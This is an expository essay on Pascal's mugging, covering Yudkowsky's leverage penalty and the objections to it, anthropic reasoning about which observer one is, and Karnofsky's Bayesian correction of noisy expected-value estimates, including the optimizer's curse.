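A penalty on probabilities is a claim about what to believe, and Yudkowsky thinks it should correspond to some way reality could be. The penalties for computing cost and for influence seem unrelated and might even be inconsistent, so he looks for a possible reality in which the combined prior would give the true frequencies.

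His candidate begins with Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a real universe. Each universe receives an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the length of the shortest program that generates it. He chose an obviously silly name so that he wouldn't mistake his confusion for a theory. Each universe divides its fluid equally among its causal nodes, so one with 3↑↑↑3 nodes gives each node 1/3↑↑↑3 of its share. This keeps the total over all universes finite however many nodes there are.

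If reality were like this, the leverage penalty would be calibrated. Suppose everyone in every universe assigns a probability of at most 100/X to controlling the fates of X others. By Hanson's count, the proportion of people who do control the fates of X others is at most 100/X in each universe, so it is also at most 100/X across all universes weighted by their fluid. Yudkowsky finds some encouragement in quantum mechanics, where the quantity that determines the probabilities of outcomes also seems to flow and divide while its total stays the same.

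It isn't clear what the fluid measures, though. It could be the probability of finding yourself at a given node or, as in Dai's proposal, how much the person at that node matters. Using it for both risks applying the same measure twice, a mistake Dai warned about in 2007. Suppose someone has to guess which of two universes he is in, and the second has twice the measure of the first. He should count a correct guess of "the second" as worth twice as much, but if he doubles both the probability and the payoff, he will count it as worth four times as much. Here the same mistake would divide the value of the mugger's offer by N twice, once because your position is improbable and again because each of his victims has so little measure, so the more people he promised to save, the less his offer would be worth.

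Yudkowsky had his own doubts about this picture. It requires either that every universe has finitely many nodes, or that there is some way to divide a finite amount of fluid among infinitely many. He admitted that part of its appeal is that it makes the sums converge, which isn't evidence that it is true. Perhaps only our uncertainty, and not reality, has to have this structure. He also worried that the picture might imply something crazy about other puzzles concerning observers. He offered the combined prior as his best current idea for how an artificial intelligence could avoid divergent expected values, but called it "recent and weak even by my standards" and thought someone might find holes in it within an hour of his posting it. He originally described the problem as semi-open, and later changed that to wide-open.

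## Objections to the leverage penalty, and the replies

Readers soon found fault with the combined prior, but Yudkowsky had already raised the most serious objection himself, in the story that gives *Pascal's Muggle* its title. (Muggles are the people in the Harry Potter books who have no magic and tend not to notice it.)

### Evidence that can never be enough

The mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The victim applies a leverage penalty, puts the chance that he could affect so many people at about one in a googolplex, and refuses. The sky then tears open, people in the next street scream, and through the gap the victim sees the mugger at a keyboard, beside a button that will save the lives. The mugger asks whether he must also rearrange the planets, or let the victim examine the program that runs the other universes. The victim still refuses. He will believe that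 the man has extraordinary powers, but nothing he could ever see would convince him that his five dollars will save a googolplex of people.

The victim's arithmetic is correct. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes about 3.3 googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates how much a person could take in over a lifetime by assuming one megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit of data. A century has about 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the data come to about 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Given the error rate, each bit of data can favour one hypothesis over another by at most about a trillion to one. A lifetime of data can therefore favour it by at most (10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup>, or about 10<sup>3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup></sup>, to one.

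Yudkowsky's own upper limit on the strength of evidence is far higher, at 10<sup>10<sup>26</sup></sup> to one. But a googolplex is 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>, so evidence that strong would only reduce the exponent from 10<sup>100</sup> to 10<sup>100</sup> − 10<sup>26</sup>, a change of one part in 10<sup>74</sup>. Under the smaller limit, the victim would need more than 10<sup>83</sup> lifetimes of perfect evidence.

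One commenter objected that the amount of data doesn't limit the strength of the evidence. In probability theory, a single bit can be evidence of a googolplex to one, provided you were that sure you would never see it unless the mugger was honest. This is true, but nobody can be that sure. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of having the same experience for some other reason, because the probability of the experience is at most 1 even if the hypothesis is true. The mugger's victim points out that his neurons could rearrange themselves at random to fake any evidence, and that the chance of this is higher than one in a googolplex.

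A more ordinary reason for doubt is that a being who can tear open the sky might also be lying about how many people he can save. The portal is good evidence that he is powerful, but it is equally probable whether he can save a googol lives or a googolplex, so it is poor evidence about the number.

A few days later, the victim is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings him some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. He works out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so he tells her that the equations must be wrong, because they would put us in a position to affect a googolplex of lives.

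She asks whether the effects of her actions on that future might balance out to about the googolth decimal place. He answers that only about a hundred billion humans will have lived before that future begins, so her share of the influence on it could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion.

This case is more troubling than the one in the alley, because nobody is asking for money and everything we know supports the theory. The physicist has a less drastic option. Because the penalty applies to our position and not to the laws of nature, he could accept the equations and conclude that something will prevent those people from existing, whatever we do. But he would then be surer of this obstacle than any evidence could make him, without knowing what it was.

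People can also become impossible to persuade when no enormous numbers are involved. Yudkowsky describes a person who thinks she may be doing important work but remembers that many deluded people think the same. She accepts without question that the odds against her are a million to one, then dismisses any evidence that might overcome those odds because a deluded person would also find it convincing. Yudkowsky considers this a mistake, not a consequence of the leverage penalty.

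### Paying without believing

The victim can disbelieve the mugger and still hand over the money. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives and again opens the sky. That morning, the victim would have put the chance of seeing this at less than one in a billion, and he takes it as evidence of at least a billion to one that the mugger is honest. This raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10<sup>9</sup>/3↑↑↑3, which is still tiny. But the expected value is now a billion lives, so the victim pays while insisting that the mugger is lying.

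The number of lives makes no difference. If the mugger promises N lives and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of R, the expected value is

N × (1/N) × R = R lives.

An offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives with the same portal would also be worth a billion. So the victim does respond to evidence, in exact proportion to its strength.

The prior also needs a complexity penalty, which the dialogue leaves out. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the expected value is R × 2<sup>−100</sup> lives. With the portal, the offer is then worth less than 10<sup>−21</sup> of a life, and the victim should keep his money until he has seen about 100 bits of evidence. This part of his scepticism does not depend on leverage, because an equally complicated story about saving one person would carry the same 100-bit penalty.

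The leverage penalty stops large numbers alone from swaying the victim, but strong evidence still can. A hundred and fifty bits of evidence for the 100-bit story would make the offer worth 2<sup>50</sup> lives, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, which is far more than the population of the Earth. He would have to put the mugger's request before everything else in his life while remaining almost certain that it was a fraud.

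The victim's disbelief would also affect any decision with ordinary stakes. Suppose the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, a new comet will appear next month. Most people who had just watched the sky open would take a bet on the comet at a million to one. The victim should see no reason to, unless he thinks the mugger might produce a comet even if he is lying about the lives. He acts on the mugger's claim only when the enormous payoff it promises is at stake.

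Yudkowsky found this reasoning a bit suspicious and overly clever, although less stupid than ignoring the portal. It made him nervous that someone could hand over five dollars while claiming a probability of 10<sup>9</sup>/3↑↑↑3 that it would do any good.

### Admitting that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky thinks he would really pay, offer another twenty dollars for some further requests, and listen carefully to anything the mugger said about estimating probabilities. He would conclude that he had been wrong to give the story a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3.

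Suppose you give a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> to something specific enough to write down in advance, and then find evidence that favours it by 10<sup>10</sup> to one. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 10<sup>−90</sup>. Yudkowsky says you should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether you miscalculated the prior. If a claim is false, the chance of finding such strong evidence for it is at most one in 10<sup>10</sup>. Someone with well-calibrated priors and one opportunity a day should therefore expect to wait ten billion days, or about 27 million years, to be misled so badly. A mistake in the prior is a much more likely explanation.

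The mugger has a good answer to this. If the victim already knows how he would respond to the portal, he can work out what he should believe now. The probability of a hypothesis H is at least the probability of seeing some evidence E, multiplied by the probability of H once you have seen it:

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H|E).

Suppose the victim gives one chance in a trillion to seeing the sky open, and would give one chance in a million to the mugger's story if he saw it. Then, even before seeing it, he must give the story at least one chance in 10<sup>18</sup>, and at that probability saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth any amount of money. The mugger in the dialogue argues from the limit on how much evidence a person can receive in a lifetime and arrives at a probability of 10<sup>−10<sup>26</sup></sup>, which is also more than high enough to justify paying.

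Yudkowsky admits that refusing at this point is incoherent, but he thinks it acceptable for someone with limited computing power, who doesn't know everything his own beliefs imply. Such a person might give a mathematical theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then hear of a plausible lemma that would prove it, and give 90 per cent to the theorem and the lemma both being true. These figures are inconsistent, because the theorem must be at least as probable as the theorem and the lemma together. If you asked about the theorem again, he would say 91 per cent, because he now sees better what his axioms imply.

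Similarly, he can't examine every hypothesis with care, and his probabilities must sum to 1, so he gives infinitesimal probabilities to hypotheses that nothing has singled out. Strong evidence for one of them is a reason to recheck whether its probability should have been so low. But he insists that somebody has to show him the evidence, and that imagining it is not enough.

This describes sensible behaviour very well, but it doesn't justify the tiny prior. The theorem example seems to support the mugger, because the person changes their mind as soon as someone mentions the lemma. When the mugger describes the portal and the victim notices how he would react to it, he also learns something about what his beliefs imply.

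The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 also doesn't force anyone to assign a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3; only the leverage penalty does. Nobody could distinguish anything like 10<sup>10<sup>26</sup></sup> hypotheses in a lifetime, so every hypothesis a person ever considers could have a probability above 10<sup>−10<sup>26</sup></sup> without the total exceeding 1.

The reply is even harder to build into a machine. Before the portal appears, a machine with a leverage penalty would regard such a sight as an almost certain sign of faulty sensors. If it foresaw that seeing the portal would lead it to revise its prior, it would expect that revision to be a mistake and would have a reason to alter itself now to dismiss the sight as a malfunction. Yudkowsky wanted an artificial intelligence to be able to reconsider its prior in this way, but conceded that he hadn't fully specified how.

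### Threats measured in utility

Hanson's count limits how many people anyone can be responsible for, so a mugger might avoid it by threatening something other than people. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a suggestion by another contributor, Nick Tarleton, that the mugger threaten to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, as measured by the victim's own utility function. This threat involves no population, so the victim can't argue that he is unlikely to be the one person, out of so many, in his position. If he still gives the threat a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3, he seems to be calling an event unlikely because it would be bad, which is reasoning Yudkowsky rejected in the case of the atomic bomb.

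Commenters on *Pascal's Muggle* suggested more concrete versions. In one, a madman has an immortality drug and a spaceship that repairs itself, and he threatens to keep you, and nobody else, tied up aboard it for 3↑↑↑3 years. Yudkowsky's answer to such cases is that something in the world must still produce each moment of a long life, so the relevant count is the number of causal nodes that depend on your decision. A node is as unlikely to control 3↑↑↑3 moments of one life as 3↑↑↑3 separate lives. Another commenter added that you would be very unlikely to find yourself at the beginning of a life that long. Someone replied that it isn't clear whether you can treat your present moment as a random one from your life, since you remember earlier moments and not later ones.

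Counting moments deals with the spaceship case, but it doesn't help if a single moment can be arbitrarily bad. If one second of experience could be 3↑↑↑↑3 times worse than a headache without involving more causal nodes, the mugger could still threaten the same amount of harm, and Hanson's count would not apply.

Another proposed counterexample has the same weakness. A Matrix Lord simulates one civilisation after another, and in each he makes a few people an offer. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion receives such an offer, so having this much influence isn't rare, and a penalty for rarity hardly reduces its probability. However, if everybody refuses, each later civilisation suffers a speck for every refusal in the googolplex of simulations before it. That is vastly more specks than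 its inhabitants could notice, unless one person's suffering can be unlimited.

The penalty therefore assumes that a single person or moment can matter only so much, which means it isn't purely a matter of what to believe. This assumption about value is weaker than bounded utility, because total value can still grow without limit as the number of people grows.

*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* answers Tarleton differently, proposing that utility can grow only as fast as complexity, so that describing an outcome worth n units takes at least n bits. The complexity prior then gives that outcome a probability of about 2<sup>−n</sup>, which falls far faster than the stakes rise. Wei Dai objected that a program could search all possible outcomes for one that your brain rated at minus 3↑↑↑↑3. The program would need only descriptions of your brain and of that number, which together take far fewer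 than 3↑↑↑↑3 bits. The post's author replied that the search works only if a program can compute your ratings, and no program can compute the complexity of an arbitrary outcome.

Dai accepted this and tried another case, with 3↑↑↑↑3 identical utopian planets and as many copies of a planet that is merely pretty good. A button will turn X of the utopias into copies of the other planet, where X is a random number with 10<sup>100</sup> digits. Pressing it makes the world worse but adds about a googol bits to the world's description. The author answered that complexity only sets an upper limit on utility, and that within this limit more downgrades are always worse. This reply makes the proposal consistent, but the proposal still has little to do with what people value. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed, a simple universe can give rise to many complex minds.

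### Leaving the prior alone

A more general complaint is that Yudkowsky adjusted the wrong part of the calculation. One commenter took Yudkowsky to be arguing that we can't choose our utility function, so it must be unbounded, and we therefore have to change the probabilities to stop the sums from diverging. The commenter thought we have even less freedom to choose our probabilities, because they are supposed to match the world, whereas a utility function only expresses what we want. Another replied that people can be mistaken about their preferences as well as about the world, so it isn't obvious which is easier to correct.

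In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Alex Mennen keeps the probabilities and gives up linear utility, the assumption that helping twice as many people is always twice as good. His main reason is that a linear utility function gives no coherent preferences once the expected number of people is infinite. He also argues that the value of a life can depend on what else exists. Suppose you can rescue either Alice or Bob, and you learn that someone has just made a copy of Alice and that the copy is safely on its way to a distant planet. Mennen takes this as a reason to rescue Bob, since he survives only if you rescue him, while at least one Alice survives either way.

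Nearly all of the mugger's victims would be copies of one another. A human brain has something like 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, and the number of states it can be in grows exponentially with the number of neurons. That is still tiny beside 3↑↑↑3, so there aren't enough different human minds for each victim to have a unique one. If copies add little value, the mugger is offering much less than he says.

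Two commenters argued that the offer could still be worth taking. One suggested that people could grow into minds far larger than ours, in which case there might be 3↑↑↑3 different ones worth saving. The other had the mugger ask whether the victim puts the chance that copies matter fully as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. If the victim allows any ordinary chance that each copy counts as much as the original, and weighs that possibility by the number of lives involved, the offer is again worth taking. To avoid this conclusion, Mennen has to treat linear utility as a description of what he wants, which he can reject outright, and not as a moral theory that might be true.

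People's reactions also suggest that their utility is bounded. Few people who refuse the mugger would change their minds if he added another arrow to 3↑↑↑3, and they haven't calculated a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. Someone who would never pay five dollars for a sufficiently small chance of doing good, no matter how much good, has a bounded utility function, if he has one at all. Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying for a chance of 10<sup>9</sup>/3↑↑↑3 is further evidence, since there would be nothing wrong with that purchase if utility were linear.

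Another possibility is to leave both probability and utility unchanged and consider which policy to follow. Muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if that worked as well. Similarly, anyone who pays strangers for naming large numbers will meet many strangers who do so. He can refuse all of them without believing that the chance of a real Matrix Lord is anywhere near as low as one in a googolplex. But he should pay a stranger who makes the sky open, since somebody who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars than lying.

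This explains well why a sensible person refuses before the portal and pays after it, but it doesn't fully answer the expected value calculation. The cost of attracting frauds is limited by how much money there is to steal, while the mugger offers a googolplex of lives. Even at odds of a googol to one against him, the lives outweigh all the money on Earth. A defender can reply that if the universe contains a googolplex of people, many of them reason as the victim does, and a bad policy will lose all of them their money. Both sides of the calculation are then astronomically large, and comparing them requires some view about where the victim is among all those people.

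### Which observer you are

The leverage penalty treats you as a random draw from all observers. One commenter wondered how it applies to bystanders who overhear the mugger's offer but have no decision to make. It seems that they could believe the mugger, but a bystander who decided to pay would then have to divide the probability by 3↑↑↑3.

The answer is that onlookers should be as sceptical as the victim. Another commenter used a lottery to show that this also holds with smaller numbers. Suppose a billion people enter, and one of them, Catherine, wins. On the same day, one entrant in a thousand gets a visit from a prankster who pretends to represent the lottery and runs off with their identity card. That makes a million false visits and one real one. When a man at Catherine's door asks for her card, she and her neighbours should all think he is almost certainly a prankster, because the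 odds are the same for her as for them.

This reasoning assumes that a world with more people also has more pranksters. Without that assumption, the conclusion depends on how you reason about your own place in the world. Suppose two worlds are equally probable to begin with. The small world has one person, and a fraud asks him for money. The large world has N people, one of whom meets a genuine mugger who will save the other N − 1 if paid. You are being mugged and can't tell which world you are in.

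Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in whichever world is real. You were certain to face the mugger in the small world but had only one chance in N in the large world, so the odds are N to 1 in favour of the small world. Under the self-indication assumption, the large world starts out N times more probable because it has N times as many observers. The one-in-N chance of facing the mugger there cancels that factor, so the two worlds end up equally probable.

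| N | Probability of large world, self-sampling | Expected lives saved | Probability of large world, self-indication | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 0.998 | 1/2 | 499.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,001 | 0.999998 | 1/2 | 499,999.5 |

Under the self-sampling assumption, the leverage penalty keeps the mugger's offer worth less than one life, however many people he promises to save. The penalty disappears under the self-indication assumption, so the offer's value grows with the number of people promised.

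Mennen uses a bet to argue that self-indication is the right assumption for anyone with linear utility. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone can bet on there being two. If each person risks 2 dollars to win 1 dollar, the total gain in the two-person world is 2 dollars, and so is the loss in the one-person world. These balance on average, so someone who cares equally about everybody's money should accept any better odds. Under self-indication, the two-person world has a probability of 2/3, so the bet breaks even at the same odds. Under self-sampling, the probability is 1/2, so the bettor should refuse anything worse than even odds.

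A defender of self-sampling can get the right answer by remembering that both people in the two-person world make the same decision, so accepting the bet there wins 2 dollars instead of 1. But if he can count the decisions of everyone like him, the penalty no longer limits his influence. Hanson's count shows that few individuals control the fates of many others, but it doesn't limit how many people depend on a policy that a googolplex of people share.

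Sharing a policy doesn't automatically help the mugger, though. Mennen originally supposed that there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and that a Matrix Lord approaches one of them and kills the rest if that copy refuses to pay. Readers objected that we must also consider a world with equally many copies and no Matrix Lords, in which perhaps one copy in 10<sup>10</sup> meets an ordinary fraud. Let N be the number of copies, and suppose the first world is ε times as probable as the second. A policy of paying saves about ε × N lives in expectation and costs N × 10<sup>−10</sup> × 5 dollars. Both amounts are proportional to N, so the size of the promise doesn't affect whether to pay. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, the policy is worth adopting only if ε is above 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. This has much the same effect as a leverage penalty, without any assumption about random draws.

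Mennen answers by adding a third world, which has N<sup>2</sup> copies of you. Matrix Lords approach N of them, and each of those N controls the fates of N others. The stakes are now N<sup>2</sup> lives, which outweigh the frauds in the world of N copies. Someone who doesn't want to pay can reply with a world of N<sup>2</sup> copies and nothing but frauds, Mennen can then move to N<sup>3</sup>, and so on. He compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which comes to 0 or 1 depending on where you stop. If you compare only worlds of the same size, the frauds may outweigh the real Matrix Lords every time, but linear utility gives no reason to group the worlds like that.

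Self-indication calculates the chance that a mugger is honest by dividing the expected number of people who meet honest muggers by the expected number who meet any mugger. This gives the right bets in simple cases, but when the expected population is infinite, it can mean dividing infinity by infinity, which gives no answer. Self-sampling does give a definite probability in this case, but it leads to the wrong bets for someone who adds up benefits across people.

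Mennen sees one good way to keep a form of linear utility, which is to give every experience a share of a fixed total, like Yudkowsky's reality fluid. Suppose an agent thinks that its own share is 10<sup>−100</sup>, and the mugger claims to control minds whose combined share is 3↑↑↑3 times as large. Shares can't add up to more than 1, so this could be true only if the agent's own share were at most 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger can therefore offer at most the whole of existence, which is 10<sup>100</sup> times the share the agent thought it had. If the agent gives his claim a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>, it can refuse. But Mennen doubts that the universe contains any such shares. If we merely choose them, he sees no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another.

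A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* worked out that dividing each universe's share among all the steps of its program favours universes in which a large fraction of the steps belong to observers like us. We should then expect to see a universe with many inhabited planets, where hardly any civilisation ever spreads beyond its home world. As in the Doomsday Argument, we would become pessimistic about our future merely by considering where we are.

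### A prior chosen for its consequences

One of the first commenters called the leverage penalty a kludge. He argued that when a theory of knowledge and a theory of decision together produce absurd results, at least one of them is wrong, and we should find out which instead of patching the bugs we happen to notice. Another pointed out that the limit on evidence works in both directions. If a lifetime of experience can't raise a probability from one in a googolplex to something reasonable, it can't lower one that far either. What we know about how causes work comes from the same limited evidence, so a probability that small has to be in the prior from the start.

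Some people call this the "dogmatic" solution, usually as a criticism. It can look like motivated reasoning, because we become extremely confident that the mugger is lying only because we don't want to pay him. Normally we decide what to believe before we decide what to do.

The defence is that every prior is dogmatic in this sense. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If we began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, and the first 99 tosses have taught us nothing. To learn from experience, we have to begin by favouring some sequences, usually those with simple patterns. Experience can't justify this choice, because arguing that simple explanations have worked well in the past assumes that the simple pattern will continue. We favour simplicity because we couldn't learn anything otherwise. Disfavouring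 enormous influence may be justified in a similar way, since without that penalty we couldn't decide anything.

The comparison shows that we can't reject a prior merely because no evidence supports it, but usefulness is a weak guide to which prior to adopt. A rule that favoured simple patterns everywhere except in one odd case would let us learn almost as well as the ordinary rule. Likewise, many priors would make the sums converge. One could divide the prior probability by the square of the number of people affected, or give zero probability to affecting more than 10<sup>80</sup> of them. The wish for a finite expected value doesn't determine which of these to choose, and some of them would make us ignore influence we really have.

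Hanson's argument does single out a particular penalty. It divides the probability by the number of people affected because only about one in that many people could have such influence, which would be true even if nobody had thought of Pascal's mugging. The penalty also has results that its users don't want, such as the Doomsday Argument, and it fails to cover some threats they would like to dismiss, such as a single moment of unlimited suffering. A rule designed only to avoid paying the mugger five dollars would probably not have these drawbacks. In a comment on the essay, someone who appears to be Hanson wrote that the essay represented his suggestion correctly and that the penalty seems to deal with the basic problem, although he expected people to think of new cases that would upset it.

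This independent support covers the claim that few people in any finite population have great influence. It doesn't cover the further claim that you should reason as if you were a random one of them. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident in self-sampling and give self-indication the remaining 1 per cent. If p is the probability of the mugger's story before any leverage penalty and N is the number of lives, your overall probability is

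0.99 × p/N + 0.01 × p.

The second term doesn't shrink as N grows, so the penalty can reduce the probability by at most a factor of 100. For someone who sees only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the penalty is wrong, the limit is a factor of a trillion. That would greatly reduce the expected value of an offer of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days, but it would make practically no difference to an offer of a googolplex.

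The victim gets the full protection only if he refuses to average in this way. He can say that his prior is simply the one he has, not a hypothesis with some chance of being true. People who favour simple explanations have to say something similar, since a prior that allowed for every possible rule of learning would have no rule for weighing them. But they can keep their rule and still learn from whatever happens next, whereas the victim in Yudkowsky's story has to keep his even while the sky is open above him. Yudkowsky himself would give it up in that situation.

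## Treating a large estimate as a noisy measurement

If large effects are rare and mistakes are common, an estimate that an act will do enormous good may be better evidence of a mistake than of that good. This reason for doubt doesn't require counting how many people depend on whom. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

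Karnofsky was responding to donors who multiply several rough guesses to estimate how much good each charity does per dollar, then give to the charity with the highest figure. They admit that the figure may be far off, but they treat it as the expected value, reasoning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thinks this leads to absurd choices. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a 1,000-dollar suit, but you make a wild guess that 1,000 dollars of medical research would save two lives. By the donors' method, you should fund the research instead of saving the child.

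The method does not favor well-grounded estimates over shaky ones. BeerAdvocate's rankings do, because the website adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to the real reviews of each beer. If we rate restaurants in the same way, one with three 5-star reviews gets 3.97 stars, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior. Karnofsky notes that the site gives no reason for choosing ten instead of 1 or 100, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number.

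### The normal case

For charities, Karnofsky proposes a model whose mathematics Dario Amodei worked out for him. Suppose the values of the acts open to you follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of acts then have values between −1 and 1. An estimate X is the true value v plus an error, which is also normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each v after you see the estimate is proportional to the prior probability of v times the probability of getting X if v is the true value:

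e<sup>−v²/2</sup> × e<sup>−(X − v)²/(2s²)</sup>.

Multiplying this out and completing the square in v gives another bell curve, whose average is

X/(1 + s²).

This is the corrected expected value, an average of the prior's 0 and the estimate's X with weights of 1 and 1/s² respectively. An estimate of 10 is worth 8 if its error is 0.5, 5 if its error is 1, and only 0.1 if its error is 10.

The corrected value depends on how the error changes as the claim gets larger. Karnofsky supposes that the mugger's estimate is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, which means s = X. The corrected value is then X/(1 + X²), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at X = 1 and falls towards zero after that. If the error stays fixed at 1, the corrected value is X/2 and grows without limit. The boundary between these two cases is an error that grows as the square root of the claim. With s = √X,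 the corrected value is X/(1 + X), which levels off at 1.

| Estimate X | Corrected, error 1 | Corrected, error √X | Corrected, error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

The last column matches Karnofsky's intuition, and that of the commenter on Yudkowsky's post who worried less about a threat the more people it would kill.

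The same column shows that flat discounts shrink large estimates too little. A cautious donor might allow a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate is worthless and still value the act at 0.0001X. That matches the last column when X is 100, since both give 0.01, but when X is a million it gives 100 instead of a millionth. Karnofsky complains that people feel conservative when they multiply their estimates by 10 per cent or 1 per cent, although the right discount depends on the size of the claim and the quality of the evidence. In the comments, he told Toby Ord that the paper on particle colliders, which Ord co-wrote, used this kind of flat discount to allow for its own possible errors.

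The correction shrinks as independent evidence accumulates. If k independent estimates all equal X, the variance of their average error is s²/k, so the corrected value is X/(1 + s²/k). A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, but a hundred such estimates give a corrected value of 5. This is why Karnofsky puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

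### Why the error might grow with the claim

Setting s equal to X is a little odd, because the quality of a measuring instrument doesn't normally depend on its reading. But if the error really were 1, estimates would have a standard deviation of only √2, and an estimate of 10 would be about a one-in-a-trillion event. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who gets such a result should doubt the prior or the error instead of settling on 5. Often it is more natural to doubt the error.

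Suppose half of all estimates have an error of 1 and half have an error of 100, and you can't tell which kind you have. An estimate of 2 is probably a careful one, and the corrected value is 0.96. An estimate of 3 is worth 1.32. An estimate of 4 is worth only 1.13, because careful estimates seldom come out so high, and an estimate of 6 is worth 0.03 because it is almost certainly careless. So larger claims can count for less even though nobody assumed that the error grows with the claim. (The corrected value eventually rises again, reaching 1 for an estimate of 10,000, because no error in this example is worse than 100.)

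A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* pointed to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which also found that the top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability. The commenter added that the result requires large differences in reliability between the options. Such differences are plausible between cash grants to poor households and research on remote risks.

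### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many charities and chooses the one with the highest estimate also tends to select a large error. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) give an example with three options whose true values are all 0. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options the highest averages about 1.54, and with a hundred about 2.51. A donor who picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by these amounts on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) offers the same explanation for second dates that are less exciting than the first.

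The curse weakens as the options move apart, because the best one is then usually chosen. When the true values of the three options are 1 apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported only 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation. A consultant, Tim Nieman, found the mistake, and Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007.

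Their remedy is to shrink every estimate before ranking. If the prior average is m, the true values have a standard deviation of t and the errors one of s, then the corrected value is

m + (X − m)/(1 + (s/t)²),

which is Karnofsky's formula when m = 0 and t = 1. It removes the expected disappointment for a simple reason. The corrected value is the average true value of an option given everything the estimates reveal, and the choice of option depends only on those estimates. So whichever option wins, its true value is on average what the chooser expected, provided that the prior and the errors are as he supposed.

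If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers all of them in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The donor overestimates the winner but still does best to choose it. When some estimates are noisier than others, the highest one may no longer be the best choice.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulates thirty charities whose true effects average 0 lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Fifteen are "grounded", with an error of 50 lives in their estimates, and fifteen are "speculative", with an error of 200. The speculative ones are no better on average, but one of them has the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time. Funding the best-looking grounded charity saves nearly twice as many lives as funding the best-looking speculative one.

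The formula explains this result. The highest of fifteen draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. Speculative estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) = 224 lives, so the best one averages about 388 lives, of which a fifth, or about 78, are real. The best grounded estimate averages about 194 lives, of which four fifths, or about 155, are real. When titotal multiplies the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the grounded ones by 0.8, the simulation chooses a grounded charity 90 per cent of the time and saves more lives than either of the simpler policies.

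A large error alone doesn't justify a large discount, because the discount depends on the ratio s/t. If the speculative charities also had true effects four times as spread out, they would get the same discount as the grounded ones, and the best of them would be a much better buy.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

A prior with heavier tails gives more probability to extreme values. A normal prior has extremely thin tails. It makes a value of 10 less probable than a value of 0 by a factor of e<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so it takes about 72 bits of evidence to make the two equally probable. A value of X takes about 0.72X² bits. An effect a thousand times the usual size therefore takes about 720,000 bits, whereas overcoming a leverage penalty of one in a thousand takes about 10. The victim who would not believe the mugger even while the sky was open would be even harder to persuade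 if he had Karnofsky's normal prior.

Critics on LessWrong, where Karnofsky also posted his argument, replied that his conclusion depended almost entirely on the prior. A normal prior looks implausible even in cases far less extreme than Pascal's mugging. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. A normal distribution gives a charity about one chance in 30,000 of being four standard deviations above the average, and less than one in 700 billion of being seven above it. Someone who had used such a prior before anyone measured the effects of vaccines would have dismissed good evidence about them.

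The critics also pointed out that a prior about charities can commit someone to beliefs about astronomy. Astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids that could hit the Earth, at modest cost. If humanity could otherwise have a very long future, this work was immensely valuable for the money. Someone who is certain that no programme can be that effective must conclude that humanity will have no such future, merely because most charities achieve little. This is the same mistake as rejecting the equations for dark energy because they would make our actions too important.

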